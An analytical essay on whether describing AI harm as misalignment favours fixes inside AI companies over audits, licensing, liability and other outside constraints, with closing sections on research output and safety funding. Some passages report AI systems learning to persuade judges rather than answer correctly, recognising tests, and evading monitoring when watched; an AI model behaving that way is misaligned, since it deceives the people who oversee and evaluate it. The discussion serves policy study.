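# Does treating AI harm as misalignment steer remedies toward technical fixes inside AI companies?

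## What counts as a fix inside an AI company, and what as a constraint from outside?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write, program, hold conversations and increasingly act for users with little supervision. These companies are usually called frontier developers or frontier labs. People who study the harm these models can do disagree about where it comes from, and so about who should deal with it. One common account treats the danger as misalignment, a fault in the model. Critics say this account favours research inside the companies and draws attention away from laws, courts and market structure. Defenders answer that the people most worried about misalignment also campaign for licences, limits on computing power and even a halt to development. Checking either claim first requires a way to tell a fix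 inside the company from a constraint outside it.

### Misalignment, misuse and structural risk

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals or behaves in ways its developers or users did not intend. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Structural risk is harm that arises from the incentives and competition around a technology, and that could not have been prevented by changing one person's conduct or one system's design.

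Definitions of misalignment vary. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from more than thirty countries and international bodies, calls a system misaligned when it tends to act against the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, defines the term more narrowly. It calls a system misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and classes harm the system did not foresee as a mistake. A model that does exactly what its maker wants, at the public's expense, can therefore be misaligned only under the first definition.

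Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued for a structural view because discussions of misuse and accidents tend to cover only the last step before the harm. Their example is Uber's fatal self-driving car crash in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe allow that more and better engineers might have helped, but regulation and legal liability act on the pressure that led the engineers to switch off the brake.

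### What alignment work consists of

Developers first train a model on vast amounts of text and other data, which gives it broad knowledge, and then adjust its behaviour in a second phase, post-training. Much alignment work happens in post-training, where people judge the model's answers and the training procedure rewards the kind they prefer. Another AI model can stand in for the human judges. Several companies also write down principles for how a model should behave and use the document to guide both training and testing. Interpretability researchers examine the model's internal workings for signs of trouble. Evaluations test what a model can do and what it tends to do. Monitoring means watching the model in use, including the written reasoning it produces before answering.

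Any of these can fail. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human judges that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. In another, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot. Models have also become better at telling tests from real use, so a good test result is weaker evidence than it once was. Shah and colleagues therefore plan for failure as well. They treat the model as an untrusted insider and say the company should restrict its access and monitor its actions.

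All of this work is technical, but none of it has to be left to AI companies. A government laboratory can run evaluations, and a law can require monitoring.

### Where anyone can step in

The first chance to intervene is the decision whether to train a model at all. Training a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, so whoever controls the chips has a say in that decision. During training, the choices concern data, feedback and security, and hardly anyone outside the developer's staff can see them.

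A company can then use the model internally, with or without selling it. Outsiders know particularly little about this stage. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent inspection of the leading companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can cause harm even if no customer ever uses it.

At release, the developer can withhold the model, give a few vetted users access, sell access through a service that it can switch off, or publish the trained parameters. Publishing the parameters makes the model open-weight, which means that anyone can download and run it and nobody can recall it.

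Incident reports, repairs, withdrawal of the product and lawsuits come after harm has happened. Every stage is affected by the structure of the industry, which includes how many companies compete, who owns the computing power, and what a company loses if it delays by a month. A competition authority or a public investor can act on that structure without changing any particular model.

Some remedies don't involve the AI developer. A supplier of laboratory reagents, for example, can screen its customers regardless of what information chatbots can provide. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue for more such measures because controlling which systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

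### Three tests

Lists of safety measures usually sort them by kind. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, by a team at MIT, sorts 831 measures from 13 documents into four groups by type of control, with technical safeguards in one and oversight structures in another. Such a list helps someone assemble a safety programme, but it does not show who can overrule whom.

Whether a measure is an in-house fix or an external constraint depends on who writes the standard, who checks whether the company meets it, and who can stop the company when it falls short. The measure is an in-house fix if the developer does all three, an external constraint if people outside the developer's control do all three, and mixed if these powers are split.

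The tests concern who controls a measure, which can differ from where it is located. US senator Adam Schiff favours placing independent monitors within AI companies to evaluate and report risks, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). Such monitors would still be an outside check if the companies could neither choose nor dismiss them.

### Five measures put to the tests

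Training on feedback is the clearest example of an in-house fix, because the developer instructs the raters, judges the result and decides whether it is good enough to sell. If the developer publishes the principles behind the training, outsiders can criticise the standard but have no power over it.

The same goes for a safety framework, even a strictly worded one. This is a developer's written plan for testing dangerous capabilities and deciding what to do about them. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues reviewed, OpenAI committed to halting development at its highest risk level until specified safeguards were in place, and Meta committed to stopping development at its own highest level. But each company decides whether a model has reached that level, and each can rewrite its plan. As of February 2026, no one had an established way to validate, before release, a developer's judgement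 that a risk was acceptable.

**An auditor the company hires** is partly an outside check on the second test. Brundage and colleagues report that developers take part voluntarily and negotiate scope, access and publication in confidential contracts. Assessors rarely get more than a few weeks, and rarely if ever see training data or the model's internals. They also need the company's goodwill to see its next model, which gives them a reason to soften bad news. Brundage and colleagues warn that inspection can become rubber-stamping when the audited company pays. They list payment by insurers, a regulator's fund or an industry levy as alternatives, without choosing among them. Several of them work for organisations that carry out such assessments, which makes their candour about the weaknesses more persuasive. The auditor also has no power to stop anything the company does. A voluntary audit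 on these terms therefore counts as mixed rather than in-house, but only barely.

Government pressure can make an audit more of an outside constraint. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Companies therefore can't choose whether to be audited. How much else changes depends on who picks the auditor, who sees the findings and what happens if they are bad.

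**A law that enforces the company's own plan** is the standard mixed measure. The developer writes the framework, and the state requires the developer to publish and follow it and can punish a breach. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is an example. Under such a law, unlike with a voluntary plan, a company can't quietly ignore its own rules when a competitor gets ahead. But the law only holds the company to what it has promised. Brundage and colleagues observe that companies' frameworks often set the bar for unacceptable risk very high and describe the effect of safeguards vaguely. Penalties for breaking promises also give companies a reason to promise less.

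The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also mixes internal fixes with outside constraints, but leans more toward outside constraints. Signatories must undergo independent external evaluation if they can find qualified assessors. Signing is voluntary, though a company that signs is presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026.

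**A government licence** is external on all three tests. Under licensing, nobody may train or release a model without a regulator's prior approval. Schiff's MONITOR Act, a bill before Congress in December 2026, would require approval before release; Hashim and colleagues describe it as in effect putting the Trump administration's existing practice on a formal footing. Two things can weaken the outside control. A regulator short of staff may borrow the industry's tests, or lean on the applicant's own results. And a licence that attaches only to release leaves training and internal use in the company's hands. (Whether licensing also shelters the companies already in the lead is a separate dispute.)

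**A damages award** is also an external constraint. Legislatures and courts set the standard, a judge or jury applies it to the evidence, and the court orders payment. Where the standard is reasonable care, courts often consider what other companies in the trade do, so industry practice can still influence the outcome. An award also meets the third test less fully, because the company can pay and choose to continue the same conduct. It deters little if the company could never pay the full amount.

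### Whom the existing frameworks put in charge

Deirdre Mulligan, Nik Marda and Victor Zhenyi Wang asked similar questions about five official frameworks in *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, an essay for Columbia University's Knight Institute. They examined whom each framework assigns to manage risk, by what methods, and at what point in the system.

| Framework | Who manages the risk | Where the effort goes |
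|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The companies that provide or deploy AI, largely without outside involvement; external evaluation where AI is, or helps keep safe, certain products | General-purpose models and high-risk systems |
| US guidance to federal agencies | The agency using the AI, preferably through staff who did not build or deploy it | Particular uses that affect rights or safety |
| Research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute | Chiefly model developers, whose safeguards the institute studies | The model |
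| Risk framework of the US standards agency NIST | Anyone who designs, develops, deploys, evaluates or uses AI | Context of use, data, model and output |
| Voluntary commitments to the White House, 2023 | The companies that made them | Attack-testing of models, sharing of information, protection of unreleased parameters |

They conclude that the general pattern "often ends up being self-regulation". They also find that the work done in practice is narrower than the documents describe. NIST's framework covers organisations as well as software, but the agency's later work has concentrated on technical guidance for developers. When the American and British institutes jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, they relied mainly on benchmarks already standard in the industry.

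The comparison shows who does the assessing more clearly than who can impose penalties. "Self-regulation" describes the 2023 commitments well but the AI Act only in part, because the Act is binding law with penalties, and the three tests would class most of its duties as mixed. The federal guidance governs the state as a customer, so when an agency tests a system it has bought, the tester is already outside the developer. The Knight Institute paper openly calls many criticisms of model-centred governance compelling.

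They want the companies to remain involved. Following the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, they assess anyone who might manage a risk on independence, representativeness, expertise and operational capacity. Developers have plenty of technical expertise and capacity but little independence. Other scholars, including Cary Coglianese and Colton Crum, agree that the companies lack independence but would still have them manage the risks, because they think public bodies are too far behind in skill and resources for anything else to be realistic.

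Several parties can act on the essay's worked example, sexual images of real people made or spread without their consent. Compilers of training data can filter it against databases kept by organisations that work with victims. Payment firms can cut off the sellers, search engines can remove the results, and a 2025 American law requires platforms to take an image down when the victim gives notice. Developers can also test what images their models will produce, which is the only one of these remedies that has to involve the model.

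## Why would calling harm misalignment favour technical work inside labs?

A payment firm that cuts off sellers of fake sexual images makes people safer without touching a model. Critics think that anyone who describes AI harm as misalignment will tend to overlook remedies of that sort. They seldom set the argument out step by step, but it rests on four premises:

1. To call a harm misalignment is to place its cause in the model.
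2. People look for the remedy where they have placed the cause.
3. Only the developer can change the model.
4. Attention, money and authority are limited, so whatever goes to developers is lost to outside constraints.

The conclusion needs all four, and some hold up much better than others.

### Is the cause in the model?

The critics' best-known slogan is the title of *AI safety is not a model property*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024). They reject the model-property view, that a model is safe or dangerous in itself, whatever the setting in which people build and use it. A phishing email, for example, is usually an ordinary email that asks the reader to click on a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never receives, so a developer can stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails. Biological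 weapons raise the same problem, since most of the questions an attacker would ask concern ordinary laboratory work. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences outside the model, for instance in email scanners and lists of blocked addresses.

This is a good argument against relying on models to refuse, but it mainly concerns misuse. A model that writes a phishing email for a criminal is doing what its user intends, so it isn't misaligned in the usual sense. Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument also applies to accidents, though less strongly. They allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used and which developers should train models to refuse. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use, and that blanket statements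 against either don't help. This hardly conflicts with Narayanan and Kapoor's position.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) provides better evidence on accidents. It compares real failures with a well-known 2016 list of technical safety problems, which sorted accidents by the point in the design process where something went wrong. In one of these failures, a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck in Florida in 2016. Press reports concentrated on the software's failure to distinguish the truck's white side from the sky. But the driver could have overridden the software, a safety feature that technical papers recommend, and did not. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, named overreliance on automation among the key causes, because the car's way of monitoring the driver's hands on the wheel did not keep him attentive.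 Before Uber's fatal crash two years later, managers could review their test drivers' behaviour but rarely did, and the board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, draws on system safety, an engineering discipline that has dealt with dangerous software for decades. System safety treats safety as a property of the whole arrangement of software, operators, managers and rules, so a reliable model can still be part of an unsafe arrangement. Dobbe complains that the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report recognised this approach in its text but left it out of the executive summary.

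Some harms also cannot be blamed on any single model. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, cites an experiment that compared single AI agents with organisations of several agents, all built from models trained to follow Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The organisations met business goals more effectively but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann warns against stretching the word misalignment to cover such cases. If people call a system misaligned whenever something bad follows, misalignment explains every failure and nobody can test for it. Großmann wants to judge alignment against a target fixed in advance, just as courts judge negligence by what the defendant could have known at the time.

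### Whose goals?

Someone has to choose that target, and the choice determines whether a given harm counts as a fault in the model. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. A system is directly aligned when it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of its effects on anyone else. It is socially aligned when its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

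They illustrate the difference between direct and social alignment with an invented developer called Mark, whose recommendation system maximises the time people spend on a social network and also increases political polarisation. If this dismays Mark, the system has a direct alignment problem, because he gave it too narrow a goal. If he learns of the polarisation and carries on, the system is doing what its operator wants, and it has a social alignment problem. The software and the harm are the same in both cases, but what Mark wants differs, and no researcher could discover that by inspecting the model.

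Better engineering doesn't close the gap between the operator's interests and society's. If a system is worth *b* to its operator and does harm worth *h* to other people, the operator will run it whenever *b* is above zero, but society would want it to run only when *b* is above *h*. Work on direct alignment raises *b*, since the system does more of what the operator wants, but may leave *h* unchanged. A tax of *h*, or a duty to pay damages of *h*, reduces the operator's gain to *b* − *h*, so the operator benefits from running the system only when *b* is above *h*.

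Korinek and Balwit therefore look to laws, taxes and social norms. They don't want to push every *h* to zero, because a system that creates much value and displaces some jobs may be worth having. They also don't think society has a complete ranking of outcomes to give a machine. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining individual preferences, short of dictatorship, reliably produces one. They would settle for systems that respect choices people broadly agree on, and leave the rest to politics.

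Raji and Dobbe describe a real case with this structure. Netflix ran a public contest to improve its recommendations, using customers' viewing records. The company wanted more accurate recommendations, and the harm fell on the customers whose records it had exposed. Netflix cancelled a recommendation contest after some of these customers sued. Raji and Dobbe doubt it would have been so willing to compromise if the law had not protected video records.

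LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that misalignment can come from a badly specified objective, from people's inability to see what the system is doing, or from conflict among the people it affects. Anyone who uses the word this way is already asking for whom a system is aligned and who gets to contest the answer. The claim that the word places the cause of harm in the model is therefore wrong for broad definitions like this one, though fair for narrow ones such as Google DeepMind's.

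### From the cause to the remedy

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that people who look only at the last step before a harm ask how a more patient engineer would have behaved, or how to change a wrongdoer's motives or access. Often the risk would be much the same whoever the engineer or wrongdoer was. They compare such harms to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set off the slide. The framing also affects who gives advice, since people worried about accidents turn to machine learning scientists and engineers.

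But Zwetsloot and Dafoe associate last-step thinking with remedies such as ethical guidelines, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for the culpable. A company can write its own guidelines, but restrictions and punishment usually come from the state. Narayanan and Kapoor's list is just as mixed. They blame the model-property view for companies' heavy spending on attack-testing and researchers' frantic repairs to alignment methods, and also for campaigns to restrict open-weight models and policymakers' search for a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. Restrictions on open models and compute thresholds are external constraints. Narayanan and Kapoor think poorly of them, but anyone who believes the danger is in the model has an obvious reason to want the state to control models.

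A technical cause doesn't excuse the company either. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, made this point in a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To Shah, the word "structural" more strongly suggests that no person or organisation did anything wrong. If Shah is right, some of the critics' vocabulary could make it harder to hold a company responsible.

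The clearest counterexample comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation long associated with research on misalignment. Großmann quotes its demand that all AI development stop until someone has solved the alignment problem, and offers this as proof that even the fiercest critics of AI companies treat alignment as something to solve once and for all. The quotation does show that, but the institute is also calling for about the most severe external constraint anyone has proposed.

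What connects the diagnosis to the ban is doubt about the repair. If a developer could train misalignment out of a model and prove it had done so, an in-house fix might be enough. If it can't, there is a case for forbidding the training. Großmann gathers several grounds for doubt:

- For sufficiently expressive systems, no general procedure can decide whether the system meets an alignment requirement on every possible input.
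- Monitoring becomes less reliable when AI agents know that someone is watching.
- Even very rare failures add up. If people use a system ten million times a day and it fails once in a million uses, it fails ten times a day.

The mathematical results concern the worst case, and Großmann grants that developers can meet narrow, well-specified goals. Großmann concludes that institutions should adapt now, because waiting for a solution that may never come delays measures they already need. So the same doubts can support a ban or a programme of social resilience, neither of which is a fix made inside AI companies.

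Others think developers could solve the problem but won't do so without outside pressure. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell believes safe, aligned AI is possible but doubts it will arrive without regulation. Companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risk people accept from nuclear reactors, he argues. The same article cites the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety could together cut the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) predicts that customers will pay for safety as they use AI in more critical work, but that this will happen too late because markets and institutions adapt more slowly than the technology.

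People who agree that the cause of a harm lies in the model still disagree about how well the developer's fix would work and whether the developer would make it without pressure.

### Who makes the repair and who sets the standard

Anyone with enough hardware can modify an open-weight model, but if the developer keeps the trained parameters private, the developer is largely the only one who can change the model. Even then, the developer doesn't have to be the one who decides what counts as safe.

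In aviation, the manufacturer does the technical work, while a public body sets the standard, checks the result and can keep planes on the ground. After two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, regulators around the world grounded the type. Boeing changed the flight-control software, but American airlines could not carry passengers in the plane again until the Federal Aviation Administration approved the changes, about twenty months after the grounding.

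The same case shows how outside control can weaken. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute recounts that Boeing had redesigned the aircraft around larger, more efficient engines to compete with a rival's new model. The regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. An AI regulator would start from an even weaker position, because aircraft certification rests on decades of accident investigation and agreed tests, while nobody has an agreed test for whether a model is aligned.

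Even so, the law can set a standard for a model's behaviour from outside the company. Korinek and Balwit give the example of lending. When individual loan officers decided who got credit, inspectors struggled to tell whether they were biased. A rule against bias is easier to check when it applies directly to a lender's algorithm, though the lender's engineers still have to fix the model.

Some critics are mainly concerned with who has authority over AI. Snoswell (2023), in The Conversation, objects that treating alignment as a technical problem "puts power in the wrong place", because technologists end up deciding which risks and values count. Talk of alignment also makes AI companies look like the public's protectors against rogue machines, even though they build the machines. Snoswell expects alignment research to be useful but wants public debate and democratic institutions to make the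 rules. A legislature could set those rules and still leave every technical fix to the developer.

Narayanan and Kapoor add a practical reason for third parties, rather than developers, to lead adversarial testing. A developer that finds its model giving dangerous answers can retrain it and avoid bad press, so it has a reason to look for them. But if it finds that criminals can use the model for hacking in ways that no training will prevent, it has to admit that it is knowingly releasing a tool for attackers, so it is better off not finding out.

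### Does work inside labs displace everything else?

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, makes the fullest case that treating AI harm as misalignment steers remedies toward technical fixes inside AI companies. It criticises longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate present decisions. It argues that multiplying even a small probability of extinction by a practically endless number of future lives makes every present harm look negligible, so attention and resources go to imagined catastrophes. It also argues that companies find this focus comfortable, because either AI stays controllable and profits continue, or it becomes uncontrollable and profits no longer matter.

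Multiplying harm by probability favours some problems over others, but it doesn't determine who should solve them. If a catastrophe would do harm *V*, and a measure lowers its probability by *d*, the measure is worth *d* × *V* whether it comes from a laboratory or a treaty. A huge *V* is as good an argument for inspectors as for researchers. It can also support measures that would be very bad for AI companies' business, such as the complete shutdown Eliezer Yudkowsky calls for in an article that the AlgorithmWatch paper cites in a note. Loi and colleagues concede that accountability for present harms and research on long-term safety could in theory inform each other. They also mention a British alignment programme that governments, industry and charities fund together, so alignment work need not depend on the labs' own budgets.

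Whether a gain for developers is a loss for outsiders depends on the resource. Money given to developers can't also go to outsiders, although a funder's budget may grow. Attention to developers may well help outsiders, if an alarming story about a model draws in legislators. Authority is the most plausible case of rivalry, since a developer and a regulator can't both have the final say on a release. Employees inside a company can also lose out. The *Science* article *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) observed that major AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from current systems.

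Critch (2024) raises a different worry from within the safety field. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Critch tells researchers who hope to avoid thinking about corporate ethics or geopolitics that no technical topic is sure to help humanity. A model that obeys its user will obey a user who is building something dangerous. Tools for understanding a model's internal workings also help developers build the next one faster. Almost any method of making a model do what people want helps companies ship products sooner, so alignment research nearly always speeds up AI development as a whole. Critch doesn't oppose alignment research or blame the word for weak regulation, but advises researchers to work out who will use a result, and for what, before calling the research safe.

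Readers on the Alignment Forum, where Critch also published the essay, objected. One argued that the conclusion depends on which danger is greater, because someone who mainly fears a system that nobody can steer has good reason to work on obedience, even if this makes powerful AI arrive sooner. Another pointed to technical work that seems overwhelmingly positive, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and alarming demonstrations. Regulators can also use these tests and demonstrations, so some technical research strengthens outside constraints.

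The safety researcher David Krueger explains the economics behind Critch's worry in a talk, *Sociotechnical AI safety*. Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful. A somewhat better aligned system is useful enough to sell but still not trustworthy, so partial success at alignment creates an incentive to take the risk. Krueger imagines a developer who can make a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths. At ten million dollars a life, roughly the figure US agencies use in cost-benefit analysis, the expected harm *h* is 80 billion dollars, while the developer's benefit *b* is one billion.

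### A strong claim and a weak one

Critics move between two claims about cause. The strong claim is that the framing leads people to neglect outside constraints, and that they would have demanded more of them if they had described the same harms differently. The weak claim is that companies adopt a framing that suits them and would resist outside constraints under any description. Changing the vocabulary would help if the strong claim is true, but if only the weak one is true, companies would find other words to suit them.

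*The Artificiality of Alignment* (Dai, 2023) makes the most careful case for the weak claim. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment team, defined an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what a human wants it to do. That definition lets engineers start work without deciding whose wants count or whether those wants are good. Dai likens training on human feedback to a focus group and suspects that much alignment work is "product development in disguise". Dai doesn't ask anyone to stop doing this work, but doubts it is a coincidence that the main lines of alignment research are so well suited to building better products. Dai adds that OpenAI lobbied for lighter regulation while publicly calling for more government involvement.

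Gebru and Torres (2024), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, trace the goal of building artificial general intelligence to the twentieth-century eugenics tradition and accuse the movement behind it of using the language of safety "to evade accountability". Narayanan and Kapoor instead argue that the view of safety as a property of the model survives because it would be convenient for everyone. If it were true, companies could decide with confidence what to release, researchers could apply the methods they have, and liability would be simple. Dobbe suggests that computer scientists dominate the field and use the tools they know.

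The remedies differ as much as the explanations.

| Work | What accounts for the neglect | Who should do more |
|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Attention to the last step before the harm | Legislatures, agencies and courts; countries acting together |
| Raji and Dobbe | Attention to the developer's control of the system | Affected communities, in setting safety requirements |
| Snoswell | Treatment of safety as a technical problem | Democratic institutions |
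| Dai | Companies' need to sell products | People who don't stand to gain from wide use of AI |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | A convenient assumption | Third-party testers; defenders of email and other targets |
| Gebru and Torres | The pursuit of general intelligence | Researchers, by building systems for defined tasks |
| Loi and colleagues | Longtermist arithmetic that suits companies | Parliaments, workplaces and communities |
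| Großmann | Belief in a one-time solution | Institutions, together with developers |
| Critch | Researchers' wish for a topic that always helps | Researchers, by asking who will use their work |

Gebru and Torres's advice could take effect without any new law, and so could Critch's. The strong claim fits Zwetsloot and Dafoe, Snoswell and Großmann best, because they think the way people describe the problem directs their efforts. Loi and colleagues combine the strong and weak claims. But none of these works tests whether the description affects which remedies people choose. They show that technical descriptions and technical remedies occur together, which we would expect under either claim.

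An experiment could test whether describing harm as misalignment steers people toward technical fixes. Researchers would give two randomly assigned groups the same facts about an incident, but describe it to one group as a model's misaligned behaviour and to the other as a company's careless release. If the description has this effect, readers of the misalignment version should be less willing to support licensing or liability. The results would be better evidence about the public than about officials, who hear from lobbyists for months.

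If the framing itself steers people toward in-house fixes, those who use it but don't profit from AI should prefer such fixes too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute plainly doesn't, which counts against any simple version of the strong claim. The evidence isn't conclusive, because committed campaigners may resist an influence that works on a busy legislator.

The best evidence for the weak claim would be the timing of a company's statements. A company that uses the framing for convenience would talk about misalignment while this brings it trust and research money, then change the subject once others cite misalignment as grounds for a halt. Its lobbying would stay much the same throughout. It would be hard to explain without the strong claim if lawmakers who had been drafting outside constraints dropped them after hearing the problem described as misalignment, with no change in lobbying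 or in the facts.

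## Where do AI safety money, staff and research go?

The critics assume that most money, staff and research go to technical work inside AI companies. Universities and charities also do technical work, so whether the work is technical and whether it happens inside AI companies are separate questions. In the available figures, technical work gets the larger share. But most of the people who do it seem to work outside the companies, and the largest charitable grants go to independent groups.

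### What companies and universities publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI, mostly on models that produce text, dating from January 2020 to March 2025. A keyword search and a check by an AI model narrowed these to 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. An AI model then sorted the papers by title and abstract into eight categories: alignment, testing and evaluation, interpretability, ethics and bias, privacy and security, AI agents, policy and governance, and risks after deployment. The researchers divided joint papers among the institutions according to how many authors each had.

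The companies' safety papers were mostly about alignment and testing, and output on both topics grew quickly. The companies wrote little about policy or about risks after deployment, and left ethics and bias largely to the universities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for safety work than any of the six universities did, but only Google DeepMind also published more papers.

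Strauss and colleagues ran a separate keyword search for papers on high-risk uses and harms, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, factual errors and copyright. They found 67 company papers and 217 university papers, or 4% and 6% of everything each group had published on generative AI, not just its safety research. Only six company papers dealt with behavioural risks such as persuasion and flattery, and none dealt with addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots.

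The gap between 4% and 6% is small, so universities neglected these subjects almost as much as companies did, even though universities don't sell chatbots. Companies also gave a larger share of their papers to safety (16%) than universities did (12%). The whole field therefore seems to neglect harm after deployment, though companies neglect it more. On misinformation, for example, universities published 53 papers and companies published 8.

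Counting papers also misses work that companies don't publish. Only four papers in the collection dealt with moderation and filtering, though companies use both widely. Google DeepMind may be holding back research for competitive reasons. Each paper could have only one category, and several papers on flattering chatbots were counted under alignment, which lowered the count for risks after deployment. The definition of alignment also covered making systems helpful, so the category included some ordinary product development.

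The timing of research doesn't determine the remedy, which is a bigger problem for the critics. Regulators can use tests done before release, and a developer may respond to a study of chatbot errors in hospitals by simply retraining the model. The companies produce little research on policy and governance, the category closest to external constraints. That fits the critique, but few people would expect a company to lead research on how to regulate it.

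### Whose values the technical papers leave out

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) asked what alignment researchers mean when they promise to align AI with human values. They searched a database for papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited four influential papers on training AI systems with human preferences, and found 576. They sorted these by citations, discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94.

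Five of the researchers annotated the papers, with two reading each one. They answered thirteen questions about each paper, such as whether it defined values, treated them as measurable, or said whose values it meant. By their count, 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, and 91% named no particular group whose values the AI should follow. They also found that 82% used preferences in place of values, typically by treating many choices between two answers as a record of what people value.

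Some of these findings are more reliable than others. Smart and colleagues report average agreement between annotators of around 85%, but the figures in their table average about 70%. Annotators agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, but most papers got the same answer, so much of that agreement could be due to chance. On a standard measure that corrects for this, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored only 0.22. The finding about preferences is more reliable, with a score of 0.47.

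The sample also can't show how much research on outside constraints exists, or whether alignment researchers oppose them, because of how it was built. Papers that cite the founding work on preference training will tend to use preferences. A paper on licensing or liability would seldom cite that work, and the annotators would probably have discarded it if it did.

Many technical researchers leave the question of whose values an AI system should follow to someone else, some of them openly. Smart and colleagues quote a 2023 OpenAI paper that assumes researchers can prevent catastrophic behaviour without first settling hard philosophical questions about values. This becomes a problem when a company sells a system as "aligned" and a buyer assumes that somebody has settled those questions.

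The European Parliament uses Anthropic's models to give access to its archives. Smart and colleagues report that it based this choice on Anthropic's claim to have aligned the models with values, which nobody had independently evaluated. If they are right, the Parliament accepted a technical label in place of an outside check. This is a better example of the effect critics describe than any percentage in the study, but it is a single purchase, and one of the study's authors also wrote the account they rely on.

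### Where the grants go

The largest charitable funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly distributes the money of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding" in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Fieldbuilding includes training programmes, events and career advice. The foundation directed just over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, according to Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

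That heading leaves out governance. Coefficient Giving has one team for American AI policy and another for governance and international policy, but it gives no matching total for them. Governance also overlaps with technical work, since Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for governance work covers law, policy, international coordination and "technical AI governance", which includes tools for checking whether developers comply with rules. So nobody can divide the $1 billion into money for in-house fixes and money for external constraints.

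Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, compares thirteen funders. Its figure for Coefficient Giving in 2025 is higher because it adds up the public grant lists of two funds. These are the six largest by expected giving in 2026:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Technical safety, security, fieldbuilding, policy |
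| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250m | Defence against biological and cyber threats, model safety, AI's effects on young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Projects it recommends to major donors |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Preventing misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100m | International cooperation in Asia, safety and governance in Europe |
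| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Mostly reducing the risk of extinction from AI |

The thirteen rows add up to about $1.85 billion for 2026, more than half of it from Coefficient Giving. Manifund warns that many of the numbers are best guesses and that some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. The total excludes government grants for alignment research.

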